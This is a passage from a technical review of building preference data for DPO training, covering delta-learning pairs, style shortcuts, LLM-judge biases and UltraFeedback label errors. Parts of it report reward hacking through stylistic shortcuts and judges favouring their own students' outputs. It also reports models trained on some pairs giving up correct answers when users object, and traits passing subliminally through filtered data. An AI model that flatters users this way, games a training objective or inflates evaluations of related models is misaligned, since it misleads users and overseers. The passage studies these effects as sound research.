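The opposite mistake is to reject responses that are too good. Only two of the 21 Qwen pairings tested made Tülu worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses. The rejected ones came from the 32-billion-parameter model in one pairing and the 14-billion-parameter model in the other. The chosen and rejected responses were probably all much better than anything Tülu would write, and both kinds became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was teaching Tülu to avoid good behaviour.

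### Predicting the label from one habit

The size of the gap between the two models does not measure their other differences. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how easily a single habit can reveal which response was chosen. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen generator's responses that have some feature, such as bullet points, and let $p_r$ be the share for the rejected generator, with $p_c > p_r$. If only one response in a pair has the feature, a simple classifier picks that response as the chosen one. If both have it or neither does, the classifier guesses at random.

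If the two models write independently, the classifier is certain to be right with probability $p_c(1-p_r)$, when only the chosen response has the feature. It is right half the time when the responses match. Its accuracy is therefore

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

Suppose the chosen generator uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the rejected generator in 20%. A simple rule picks the response with bullet points and flips a coin when both or neither have them. Only the chosen response has bullet points in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, so the rule gets those right. The responses match in another 32% of pairs, and the coin flip gets half of those right, which adds 16 points. The rule's accuracy is therefore 0.80, the same as the formula's result of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2).

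Curci and colleagues assume independence, but the result holds without it. For example, two models may both tend to use bullet points when the prompt asks for a list. This changes how often their responses match, but not the accuracy.

Several weakly predictive habits together can distinguish the two models much better than one can. If three unrelated habits each appear in 80% of one model's responses and 20% of the other's, a classifier that counts how many appear in each response would correctly identify which model wrote which about 94% of the time.

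Averages over a whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics and half about programming. In mathematics, the chosen generator uses bullet points in 80% of responses and the rejected generator in 20%. In programming, the figures are reversed. Overall, both generators use bullet points half the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 0.5 and the feature looks harmless. Within each subject, though, it predicts the label with an accuracy of 0.80. A language model receives the prompt as input, so it can learn to favour bullet points in mathematics and avoid them in programming.

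### What happened when single pairs replaced a pool

To measure the effect on training, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, an older and smaller Olmo model. Several models had written the original responses, and a judge had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts and made five new versions of the dataset, each with responses from a larger and a smaller model in the same family.

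DPO with the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while DPO with the single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The two Qwen3 pairs raised the score by 0.46 and 0.67 points, but the two Olmo pairs and the Gemma pair lowered it by 0.44 to 0.88 points. The team also tested six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the pair Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B, and the original data did better for all six.

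Length was one obvious clue to which response was chosen. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. But it was longer in only 44% to 48% of the Olmo pairs, and OLMo2-1B-SFT did no better with those pairs. The team also used a version of the DPO loss that divides each log-ratio by the response's length, which reduces the advantage of long answers.

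They therefore looked for differences in style on GSM8K problems. They recorded 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the symbols around the final answer, but excluded length. A classifier using only these features reached an AUROC of 83% on one of the Olmo pairs and 100% on another pair, which the researchers included to show how extreme the problem can be. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so guessing gives 50%.

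The trained models also ranked the single-pair data correctly about 27% more often than the original data, but did no better on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, where the models improved on the training objective through shortcuts. This is plausible, but responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one also differ greatly in quality, which would make them easy to rank even without shortcuts. The team didn't remove the style differences and train again, so the evidence that these differences caused the poor results is indirect.

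Another possible cause is that some rejected responses were too good. In both Olmo pairs, the rejected response came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the finished version of the model being trained, OLMo2-1B-SFT. The finished model scores 67.5% on GSM8K, compared with 51.9% for the SFT model, so DPO may have pushed the SFT model away from answers better than its own, much as in the two Qwen pairings that harmed Tülu. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same Olmo pairs were the most helpful of the five for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which scores only 53.4%.

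It is unclear why single pairs matched judged data for Geng and colleagues but fell so far short here. The experiments used different generators, prompts and versions of the loss, and mostly smaller models. A developer can't assume that a pair that worked for one model will work for another.

### Using more generators

A larger pool of generators, like the one behind UltraFeedback, should weaken these shortcuts by putting the same habits in both chosen and rejected responses. But each generator needs responses of both kinds within each subject, not just across the dataset. Pooling also can't remove a habit that strong models share. If stronger models generally write longer answers, the chosen responses will still be longer.

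Curci and colleagues made preference pairs from nine models' responses without using a judge. Model size predicts quality poorly across model families, so they sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores. For each prompt, they drew two models from different tiers and marked the response from the higher tier as chosen. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

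| Model trained | Original data, with judge | Single pairs, average | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Three of the four models improved more with the pool than with single pairs, but much less than with the judged data. Most of the gain was on one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

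The way the team built the pool may have limited its effect. The three models in the top tier wrote only chosen responses, the three in the bottom tier wrote only rejected ones, and the middle three wrote both. Any habit common in the top tier and rare in the bottom tier would therefore still have predicted the label. The pool also used different generators from the single pairs, most of them similar to the ones that produced the original data, so some of the improvement may have come from the choice of models rather than their number.

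### When a stronger model teaches safety

Poor pairs can harm safety more than general ability. Wang and colleagues trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on pairs made in several ways from the same 10,000 prompts. With general prompts, the choice of method changed each model's average over five standard benchmarks by no more than two points.

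The differences were larger on some individual benchmarks. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 50% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when GPT-4o had written the chosen responses, and 39% when all the responses were its own. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 37% with GPT-4o's chosen responses and 43% with only its own responses.

With prompts about safety, the differences were large even on average. The test used harmful requests, including some in which the user tries to trick the model into complying. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the percentage of 100 responses that received the worst rating. In the first column of results, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. In the other two, a reward model picked the best and worst responses, from a pool of 11 models in one case and from the trained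 model's own attempts in the other.

| Model trained | GPT-4o over own response | Pool of 11 models | Own responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 39% | 29% |

All six models were least harmful after training on their own responses. Replacing GPT-4o with larger open models, or with the responses people chose in the original dataset, gave results about as bad as those in the first column. Repeating the experiment with prompts from HH-RLHF showed the same overall pattern.

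The training losses suggest why. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of about 4.6, at which a pair has 2% of its original weight in the gradient. The models went through the data three times, so they had little left to learn from for most of the run. When each model was trained on pairs of its own responses, the loss fell slowly.

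Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a response, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the models' own almost perfectly, with scores close to 1 and 0. When one model had written both responses, the scores overlapped. The models could therefore lower their loss by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning anything about harm. Across all the datasets, training on pairs that were moderately hard to separate produced the safest models. Pairs that were almost impossible to separate probably contained too little information about safety or had inconsistent labels.

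The researchers couldn't identify the shortcut. After training on the pairs with human-chosen responses, one model gave the most harmful kind of answer 51% of the time. The researchers tried three corrections to these pairs. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths, 60% after cleaning up stray formatting, and 53% after matching how relevant the responses were to the prompt.

The columns differ in whether the responses were compared, as well as in where they came from. Nobody checked whether GPT-4o's response was safer than the one it replaced. All six models had already had some safety training, so some rejected responses may have been good refusals. In the other two columns, a reward model compared the candidates. Averaged over the six models, the share of very harmful responses was 54% with GPT-4o's responses, 22% with the judged pool and 14% with the models' own responses. About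 four fifths of the improvement from the first column to the last therefore appeared with the judged pool, even though other models still supplied many of its responses. The last two columns give the fairest test of same-model pairs, because a reward model chose the responses in both. Same-model pairs have a consistent but smaller advantage there, from 2 to 15 points.

### Taking both responses from the same model

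Same-model pairs remove most of the problem that Curci and colleagues' formula describes. If one model writes both responses under the same instructions, $p_c$ and $p_r$ start out equal for every habit in every subject. A gap can then arise only from how the chosen response is picked. If a reward model gives higher scores to responses with bullet points, for example, the chosen responses will contain more of them.

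Two responses from the same model are often about equally good, so the developer has to generate several per prompt to find a useful gap in quality, and needs a judge or reward model that can recognise it. Delta learning doesn't require the extra responses or the judge. Same-model pairs also can't include a kind of answer the model never produces.

Developers can also mix the two approaches. Pan and colleagues replaced some of the rejected responses in their UltraFeedback data with ones from the model being trained. With good chosen responses, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, and 20% did no better. With poor chosen responses, the same change raised it only from 25.8 to 27.7. They didn't test safety or look at which stylistic habits the model picked up.

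## Pairs labelled by a model acting as judge

When one model writes both responses under the same instructions, the developer can't label them by origin and needs a way to compare them. Usually the developer samples several responses to each prompt, from one model or several, and has a judge or reward model score or compare them. A program then takes a high-scoring response, normally the best, as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected.

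Sampling determines which responses the judge compares. If two responses are equally good and differ only in layout, the verdict can only reflect layout or chance. The judge may also favour a response for its position, greater length, heavier formatting or similarity to the judge's own writing. Scoring each response separately avoids the position problem but requires the judge to use the scale consistently. The program also has to extract a number or letter from the judge's text, and if it extracts the wrong one, the resulting label looks the same as a correct one.

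Choosing the response with the highest score makes the judge's errors matter more, because a response can win by being overrated. Suppose the judge wrongly gives the maximum score 1% of the time. About 4% of prompts will have at least one false maximum with four candidates, and about 15% will with 16.

### Order and length

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026. Each judge compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark with expert human judgments, in both orders. A judge with no position bias would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, GPT-5.4 was 8 points away and Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B was one of the most repeatable judges in the study because it favoured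 the same position each time.

The order of the two answers affects a judge's verdict more when the choice is difficult. Swapping the answers changed the typical judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. The figure for GPT-4o-mini rose from 13% to 38%. Preference data probably contains many difficult choices, especially when one model wrote both responses.

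Length had almost no effect in the same study, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most 0.011 for every judge. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt wording and switched off the reasoning of models that normally think before answering, and they warn against generalising. The figure is also surprisingly low, because more complete answers tend to be longer and even a fair judge should therefore show some correlation. Dropping length filters because of this result would be premature.

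### Lists, bold text and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured format bias directly by collecting responses that used a certain format and making otherwise identical copies without it. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted version across 200 pairs per format, counting ties as half. GPT-4 Turbo is a general model prompted to judge, Skywork-Critic is trained to judge, and the others are reward models. An affirmative opening is a word or phrase such as "Sure" at the start of a response.

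| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

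OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data designed to remove several other biases. It has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists, so removing known biases doesn't protect a model against others.

Zhang and colleagues treat anything far from 50% as bias, which is a little strict, because a list can make instructions easier to follow and deleting a link may remove useful information. But some of the preferences are hard to defend. In an example from an earlier version of the paper (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the task was to pick a category for a news headline. Both responses gave the same category and nothing else, and the judge preferred the one in bold.

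People also favor formatted responses, though apparently less than GPT-4 does. In votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, 7.6% of preferred responses contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the others. In GPT-4's AlpacaEval judgments, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. The two sets of responses came from different models, and better models may use more bold text, so the edited pairs are better evidence about the judge.

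### From a few biased pairs to the trained model

To test how many biased pairs it takes to change a reward model, Zhang and colleagues first trained one on 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, filtered to exclude bold text and lists. It scored the version with a list higher in 51.0% of test pairs. They then added training pairs in which the chosen response had a list and the rejected response was the same text without it. Adding 0.14% (about 100 pairs) raised this share to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% (about 500) raised it to 77.5%. Adding 0.7% of bold-text pairs raised the share for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%.

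The effect was probably so strong because the original pairs no longer contained any formatting to counteract the added pairs. If thousands of pairs had lists in the chosen or the rejected response, 100 biased pairs would presumably do much less. The result is most relevant to features that are rare in a dataset, such as bold text, which appears in about 3% of UltraFeedback responses.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct then wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the responses each reward model ranked best and worst became a preference pair for DPO. After training, Llama used more bold text and lists whichever reward model had labelled the pairs, including the one trained without any formatted pairs. The reward model trained with extra bold-text pairs led to even more bold text.

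Repeated labelling increased the bias towards formatting. In iterative DPO, the model generates new responses after each round of training, which the reward model then labels. One round on 20,000 prompts, starting from a Llama model that used less formatting, produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO. The model kept producing new responses that the reward model scored too highly, which can't happen with a fixed dataset.

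Selection alone can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model biased towards bold text and lists to pick the best of up to 256 responses, without further training the model that wrote them. Among the selected responses, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. A developer who samples more candidates to get a better chosen response therefore also gets more of whatever the judge is biased towards.

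### Judges related to the generator

A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They used SFT to train a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the copies against one another.

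The measure compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate across both teachers. Suppose the GPT-4o student is compared with the Gemini student, and each teacher picks its own student 60% of the time. Each student then wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, for an average of 50%. Since 60% is 20% higher than 50%, the inflation is 20%.

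The measured inflation was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The near-zero result doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama were fair judges, because the measure detects only differences between judges. If both overrate the same style, the effect cancels out.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the generator was related to the judge, using GPT-4o, Gemini and related models. The two could be the same model, linked by inheritance (one learned from the other or from its output), or members of the same family. The table shows the average inflation on two benchmarks.

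| Relation between generator and judge | Inflation |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Whether one model had been trained on another's outputs mattered almost as much as whether the two were the same model. This is a problem because developers often don't publish what their models were trained on. The last figure may be low partly because the older judges were weaker and gave noisier verdicts.

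All these students learned by imitating a teacher's text. When the teachers only chose between two responses and the student trained on those choices with DPO, the inflation fell to 5.2%. The student picks up less of the judge's style when the judge supplies only labels, although labels alone can still pass on a hidden bias.

The judges didn't seem to recognise their own students' responses, picking them out of a pair correctly between 30% and 52% of the time. The teachers had left detectable traces, though, because a small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written a response with 82.4% accuracy. Having another model rewrite the responses to remove their style cut the inflation for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0% in that experiment.

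*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that style contributes to judges' preference for their own outputs. Ten models judged sets of story requirements selected from a shared pool, so the selections carried no writing style. The judges didn't favour their own selections when they didn't know who had made them. When a label named the source, they raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Developers should therefore remove model names from anything a judge reads.

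Preference leakage can hide a dataset's faults. Suppose a judge overrates lists, and the pairs it labels teach a model to use them everywhere. If the same judge then evaluates the trained model, the overuse of lists raises the score. A closely related model might make the same mistake as the judge. Human raters, or questions with checkable answers, give a more independent test.

### False tens in UltraFeedback

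Some labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the judge's preferences. UltraFeedback contains four GPT-4 ratings of each response, plus a written critique with an overall score. Argilla sorted the data by the overall score and found responses with very high scores but very negative critiques. Most of these had the maximum score of 10. The company first identified hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the search to about 2,000 suspect examples.

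When a judge model criticises a response harshly but gives it a score of 10, the fault probably lies in how the score was produced or recorded. A false 10 is especially harmful because it usually makes the response the chosen one, and DPO then trains the model towards an answer that GPT-4 had criticised. The version of the data used for Zephyr, a well-known open chat model, contained the same mismatch.

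Argilla reported the bug and, while work on the original data continued, made a corrected set of pairs using the average of the four ratings instead. The chosen response changed in about half the cases. Two thousand bad examples among 64,000 prompts can explain only a few percent of those changes, so most must have come from summarising the same judge's assessments differently. *Helpful or Safe?* makes a related point about UltraFeedback, that reducing four scores to one verdict forces a choice between values when helpfulness and safety conflict.

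Notus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the new pairs, beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval. But GPT-4 judges the AlpacaEval comparisons and had also supplied the ratings, so the result mainly shows that the new labels matched GPT-4's preferences better.

### How far judges agree with people

In the tests by Norman and colleagues, judges agreed with the human experts on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding those the experts called ties. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance can't fully explain this gap, although the paper attributes it to chance. With three equally common outcomes, 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.77. The κ figures presumably include the ties, in which case the judges often picked a winner where the experts saw none. In preference data, each such verdict becomes a pair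 whose label depends on something other than a clear difference in quality.

A judge's performance on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench, where κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A judge's record on general chat is therefore weak evidence of how well it will label mathematics pairs.

Switching to a different judge changes more labels than rerunning the same one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge with a typical amount of randomness agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. Human agreement in earlier studies was 81% on MT-Bench and 66% in Chatbot Arena. However, comparisons with people can make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that combining several people's ratings into one label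 often makes judges seem as good as people, or better, on items where the people disagreed.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, call the result a tie if the two runs pick different winners. If one run gives a winner and the other a tie, they keep the winner. Someone building preference data can drop the ties. In earlier work cited by Norman and colleagues, a correction based on swapping raised judges' consistency from about 60% to 85%. Swapping doubles the number of judgements and does nothing about other biases, since a judge biased towards bold text will favour it in either position.

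Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges from seven model families, the average correlation on a set of inference questions was 0.391, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise this to at most about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

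The pattern was similar on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs with known labels, where the panel got 92.7% right and the best single judge got 95.5%. But a developer needs correct answers to find out which judge is best. A panel is still useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge to trust, because on the inference questions it scored 72.0%, while its members averaged about 67.5%.

With written criteria, the judge checks a list of requirements one by one instead of deciding which response is better. Pombal and colleagues tested this with requirements that a program could verify. Judges favoured their own responses much less than in direct comparisons, but some still favoured them. On coding problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. Its rare failures may be harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three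 of four groups of solutions matched for difficulty. For most other judges it was between 0.8 and 2.2. A majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference further but did not remove it.

Judging responses against criteria may also reduce format bias. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, was nearly neutral about lists and emojis, but it had one of the strongest preferences for bold text.

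Telling a judge to be fair takes less effort, but there is little evidence that it works. Li and colleagues used human labels to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its output than wrongly rejected them. The difference was 17.8 percentage points with the original prompt and 18.3 with one meant to reduce the bias. Adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples lowered the difference to 7.3.

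One way to stop a reward model from favouring a format is to delete all the training pairs that contain it. When Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists, they lost 57% of their data. The resulting model was almost neutral about both formats but got 64.4% of RewardBench's hard chat questions right, compared with 71.4% for the original model. Their alternative keeps the pairs and trains the reward model to produce two scores, one that follows the amount of formatting and one that is as unrelated to it as possible. With only the second score, the model was also almost neutral about both formats and got 72.8% right. The method needs a way to count the format, so it can't correct a preference that nobody has identified.

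## Traits that pass through pairs without appearing in them

When a judge prefers bold text, the chosen responses contain more of it, and a developer can count the difference. Preference pairs can also pass on a habit that almost none of their responses show. Blank and colleagues found that DPO made Olmo 3 much more likely to give up a correct answer when a user objected, although the training data contains no clear examples of a model doing that.

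### Giving up a correct answer

Blank and colleagues call this habit sycophantic agreement and measure it with two-turn conversations. The user asks a multiple-choice question from MMLU, and the model answers correctly. The user then objects without suggesting another answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagrees. Switching to a wrong answer counts as sycophantic agreement, and the rate is averaged over 1,000 questions and 11 such challenges. The questions come from the 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions that all 49 models and checkpoints in the study could answer. This makes weak and strong models comparable but also means that the questions were easy.

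The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model abandoned its answer 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after the reinforcement learning that followed, so nearly all of the rise came from DPO. Training on the judged pairs alone raised the rate to 21%, less than half the full increase. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone raised it more than the full dataset did.

The rise appeared only when the user objected without naming an alternative answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges that name a particular wrong answer. The model already gave in to these 97.5% of the time before DPO, and 96.7% of the time afterwards. Six of the 11 standard challenges contain an instruction, such as "Correct yourself immediately", so part of the rise might come from the model getting better at following instructions.

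### The generators' own rates

Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses in the delta-learning pairs, gives up its answer 13.6% of the time on the same test. Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, does so 0.6% of the time. If DPO had only taught Olmo to imitate Qwen3-32B, Olmo's rate should have stayed near 14%, but it rose to more than twice that. This fits the formula from Pan and colleagues, which allows DPO to push a model's rate above those of both generators.

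To test the idea, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on the same prompts, with responses from nine models in the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. Both generators in a pair always came from the same family. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the rates at which the chosen and rejected generators give up correct answers, the predictor is

$$\ln\frac{s_c}{s_r}$$

This measure is positive when the chosen generator gives in more often than the rejected one, and it is about 3.1 for the original Qwen pair. It accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. The judged half of the Olmo data also fitted the trend when the researchers used average rates for all the models that had written chosen or rejected responses.

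The table shows four pairs of generators, each used in both directions. The generators' own rates are in brackets, and the model's rate before DPO was 12.5%.

| Chosen generator | Rejected generator | Rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
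| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

The first two rows use the same prompts and the same two generators and differ only in their labels, so the prompts alone can't explain the gap between 38.1% and 0.6%. The 38.1% comes from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 35%, which is still far from 0.6%. Training towards a very weak model did more general damage, lowering accuracy on the whole of MMLU from 56% to 39%, but the model still answered the 1,000 test questions correctly before the user objected.

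The Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B rows fit the explanation badly. The larger model gives in slightly less often than the smaller one, so choosing its responses should have lowered the student's rate a little, but the rate nearly doubled. Choosing the smaller model's responses should have raised the rate, but it halved. In both cases the result followed the generators' size rather than their sycophancy.

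Size and sycophancy are hard to separate, because within most families the larger models also give in more often. Replacing the two rates in the predictor with the generators' parameter counts gives an R² of about 0.82 on the appendix figures, slightly higher than the original predictor's. But the OLMo 2 rows favor sycophancy as the explanation, because the smaller model there is more sycophantic, and the student became more sycophantic when that model's responses were chosen. Perhaps both matter, and DPO picks up the generators' sycophancy along with something else that comes with size, such as readiness to follow instructions.

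As a remedy, Blank and colleagues suggest choosing generators with similar levels of sycophancy, and they note that a judge picking from a large pool of models should have roughly this effect. But the 14B and 4B Qwen models already had similar levels, and the student still changed a lot.

There is better evidence for the judged pool. The official Tülu 3 preference data, which a judge labelled, lowered Tülu-3-8B's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write new responses, the rate rose to 27.0%. Olmo 3's own preference data raised it to 28.6%. The effect therefore also occurs when the student isn't Olmo.

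### No examples to imitate

Blank and colleagues found little sign that the chosen responses in the Olmo 3 preference data show a model caving in. Such an example needs at least two turns, and only 4% of the data, or 10,000 pairs, has more than one. They searched those pairs for words that suggest a correction, then had a model check the 257 most likely candidates. In only 11 pairs did the user correct something factual, usually by asking for a fact the model had missed. Both responses in those pairs complied, and the chosen one was the better answer.

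A model might still learn that agreeing is generally good from single-turn pairs in which the chosen response sides with the user. To check for such pairs, Blank and colleagues had Anthropic's Sonnet 5 score every response in the dataset from 0 to 1 on how far it endorsed the user's position, without labels showing which were chosen. Chosen responses scored 0.010 lower than rejected ones on average, and about 6% of each group agreed with the user.

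The labels also generally favoured agreement only when the user was right. In the 3,761 pairs where the user held a false belief and only one response endorsed it, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time. When the belief was true, the endorsing response was chosen 87.3% of the time. If the student had learned this visible pattern, it should have become less likely to endorse users' false beliefs.

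*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three human preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, though, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Agreement visible in the pairs could contribute to sycophancy in models trained on human choices, but it can't explain the rise in Olmo 3.

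The audit looked for only one trait, so a dataset that is neutral about agreement could still favour deference or eagerness in ways that a reader would notice if asked. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening with an earlier method called phantom transfer. A model told to love a certain country answers ordinary requests, and a filter removes every answer that seems to hint at the country. Models trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference, even if they come from a different family than the model that wrote them. Researchers later found that the filtered answers kept subtle traces that people and judges could often identify by reading.

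### The rejected side and the failed filter

SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the rise under DPO. Most of the effect therefore depends on the comparison with the rejected responses. Blank and colleagues also tried six other objectives that use both kinds of response, including KTO and APO-zero, and all of them raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

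Changing the loss function evidently does not avoid the problem. The two lowest of these rates, 32.4% for APO-zero and 33.6% for KTO, were very close to DPO's. The highest was 44.5% for APO-down, but that model gave no readable answer to almost half of the challenges, so the figure means little. ORPO, which needs no reference model, reached 44.1% with almost no unreadable answers.

Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs with probe-based data attribution, which uses a model's internal activations to find the training pairs behind a change in behaviour. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs, nearly a quarter of the dataset, did not reduce sycophancy either.

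They also trained models on random samples of the delta-learning pairs. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000, and the last of these is about as high as with the whole Olmo dataset. They conclude that the signal is diffuse, meaning that a great many pairs each contribute a little. The samples alone don't prove this, because if a few thousand pairs did all the harm, a random sample would contain its share of them and the rate would still rise gradually with sample size. The failed filter is better evidence, provided that the ranking method can recognise such pairs.

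### How weak correlations add up

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) proposes how a diffuse signal could work, with pairs unrelated to a trait still pushing a model towards it. The paper builds on subliminal learning, which researchers first described in 2025. In one example, a model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, another copy of the same model trains on them, and the copy becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

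In their account, a system prompt such as "You really love owls" slightly changes the probability of every possible response, including responses about budgeting or long division. They write the log-probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ under a system prompt $s$ as a product of two lists of numbers:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, s) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(x, y)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ depends only on the system prompt and $\psi(x, y)$ only on the prompt and response. Each list has around 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts. In earlier measurements on a range of language models, approximations of this kind worked well.

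The trait then corresponds to the direction $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, the difference between having the system prompt $s$ and having none. A preference pair also has a direction, $\psi(x, y_c) - \psi(x, y_r)$. If the two directions are slightly aligned, training on the pair moves the model slightly towards the trait.

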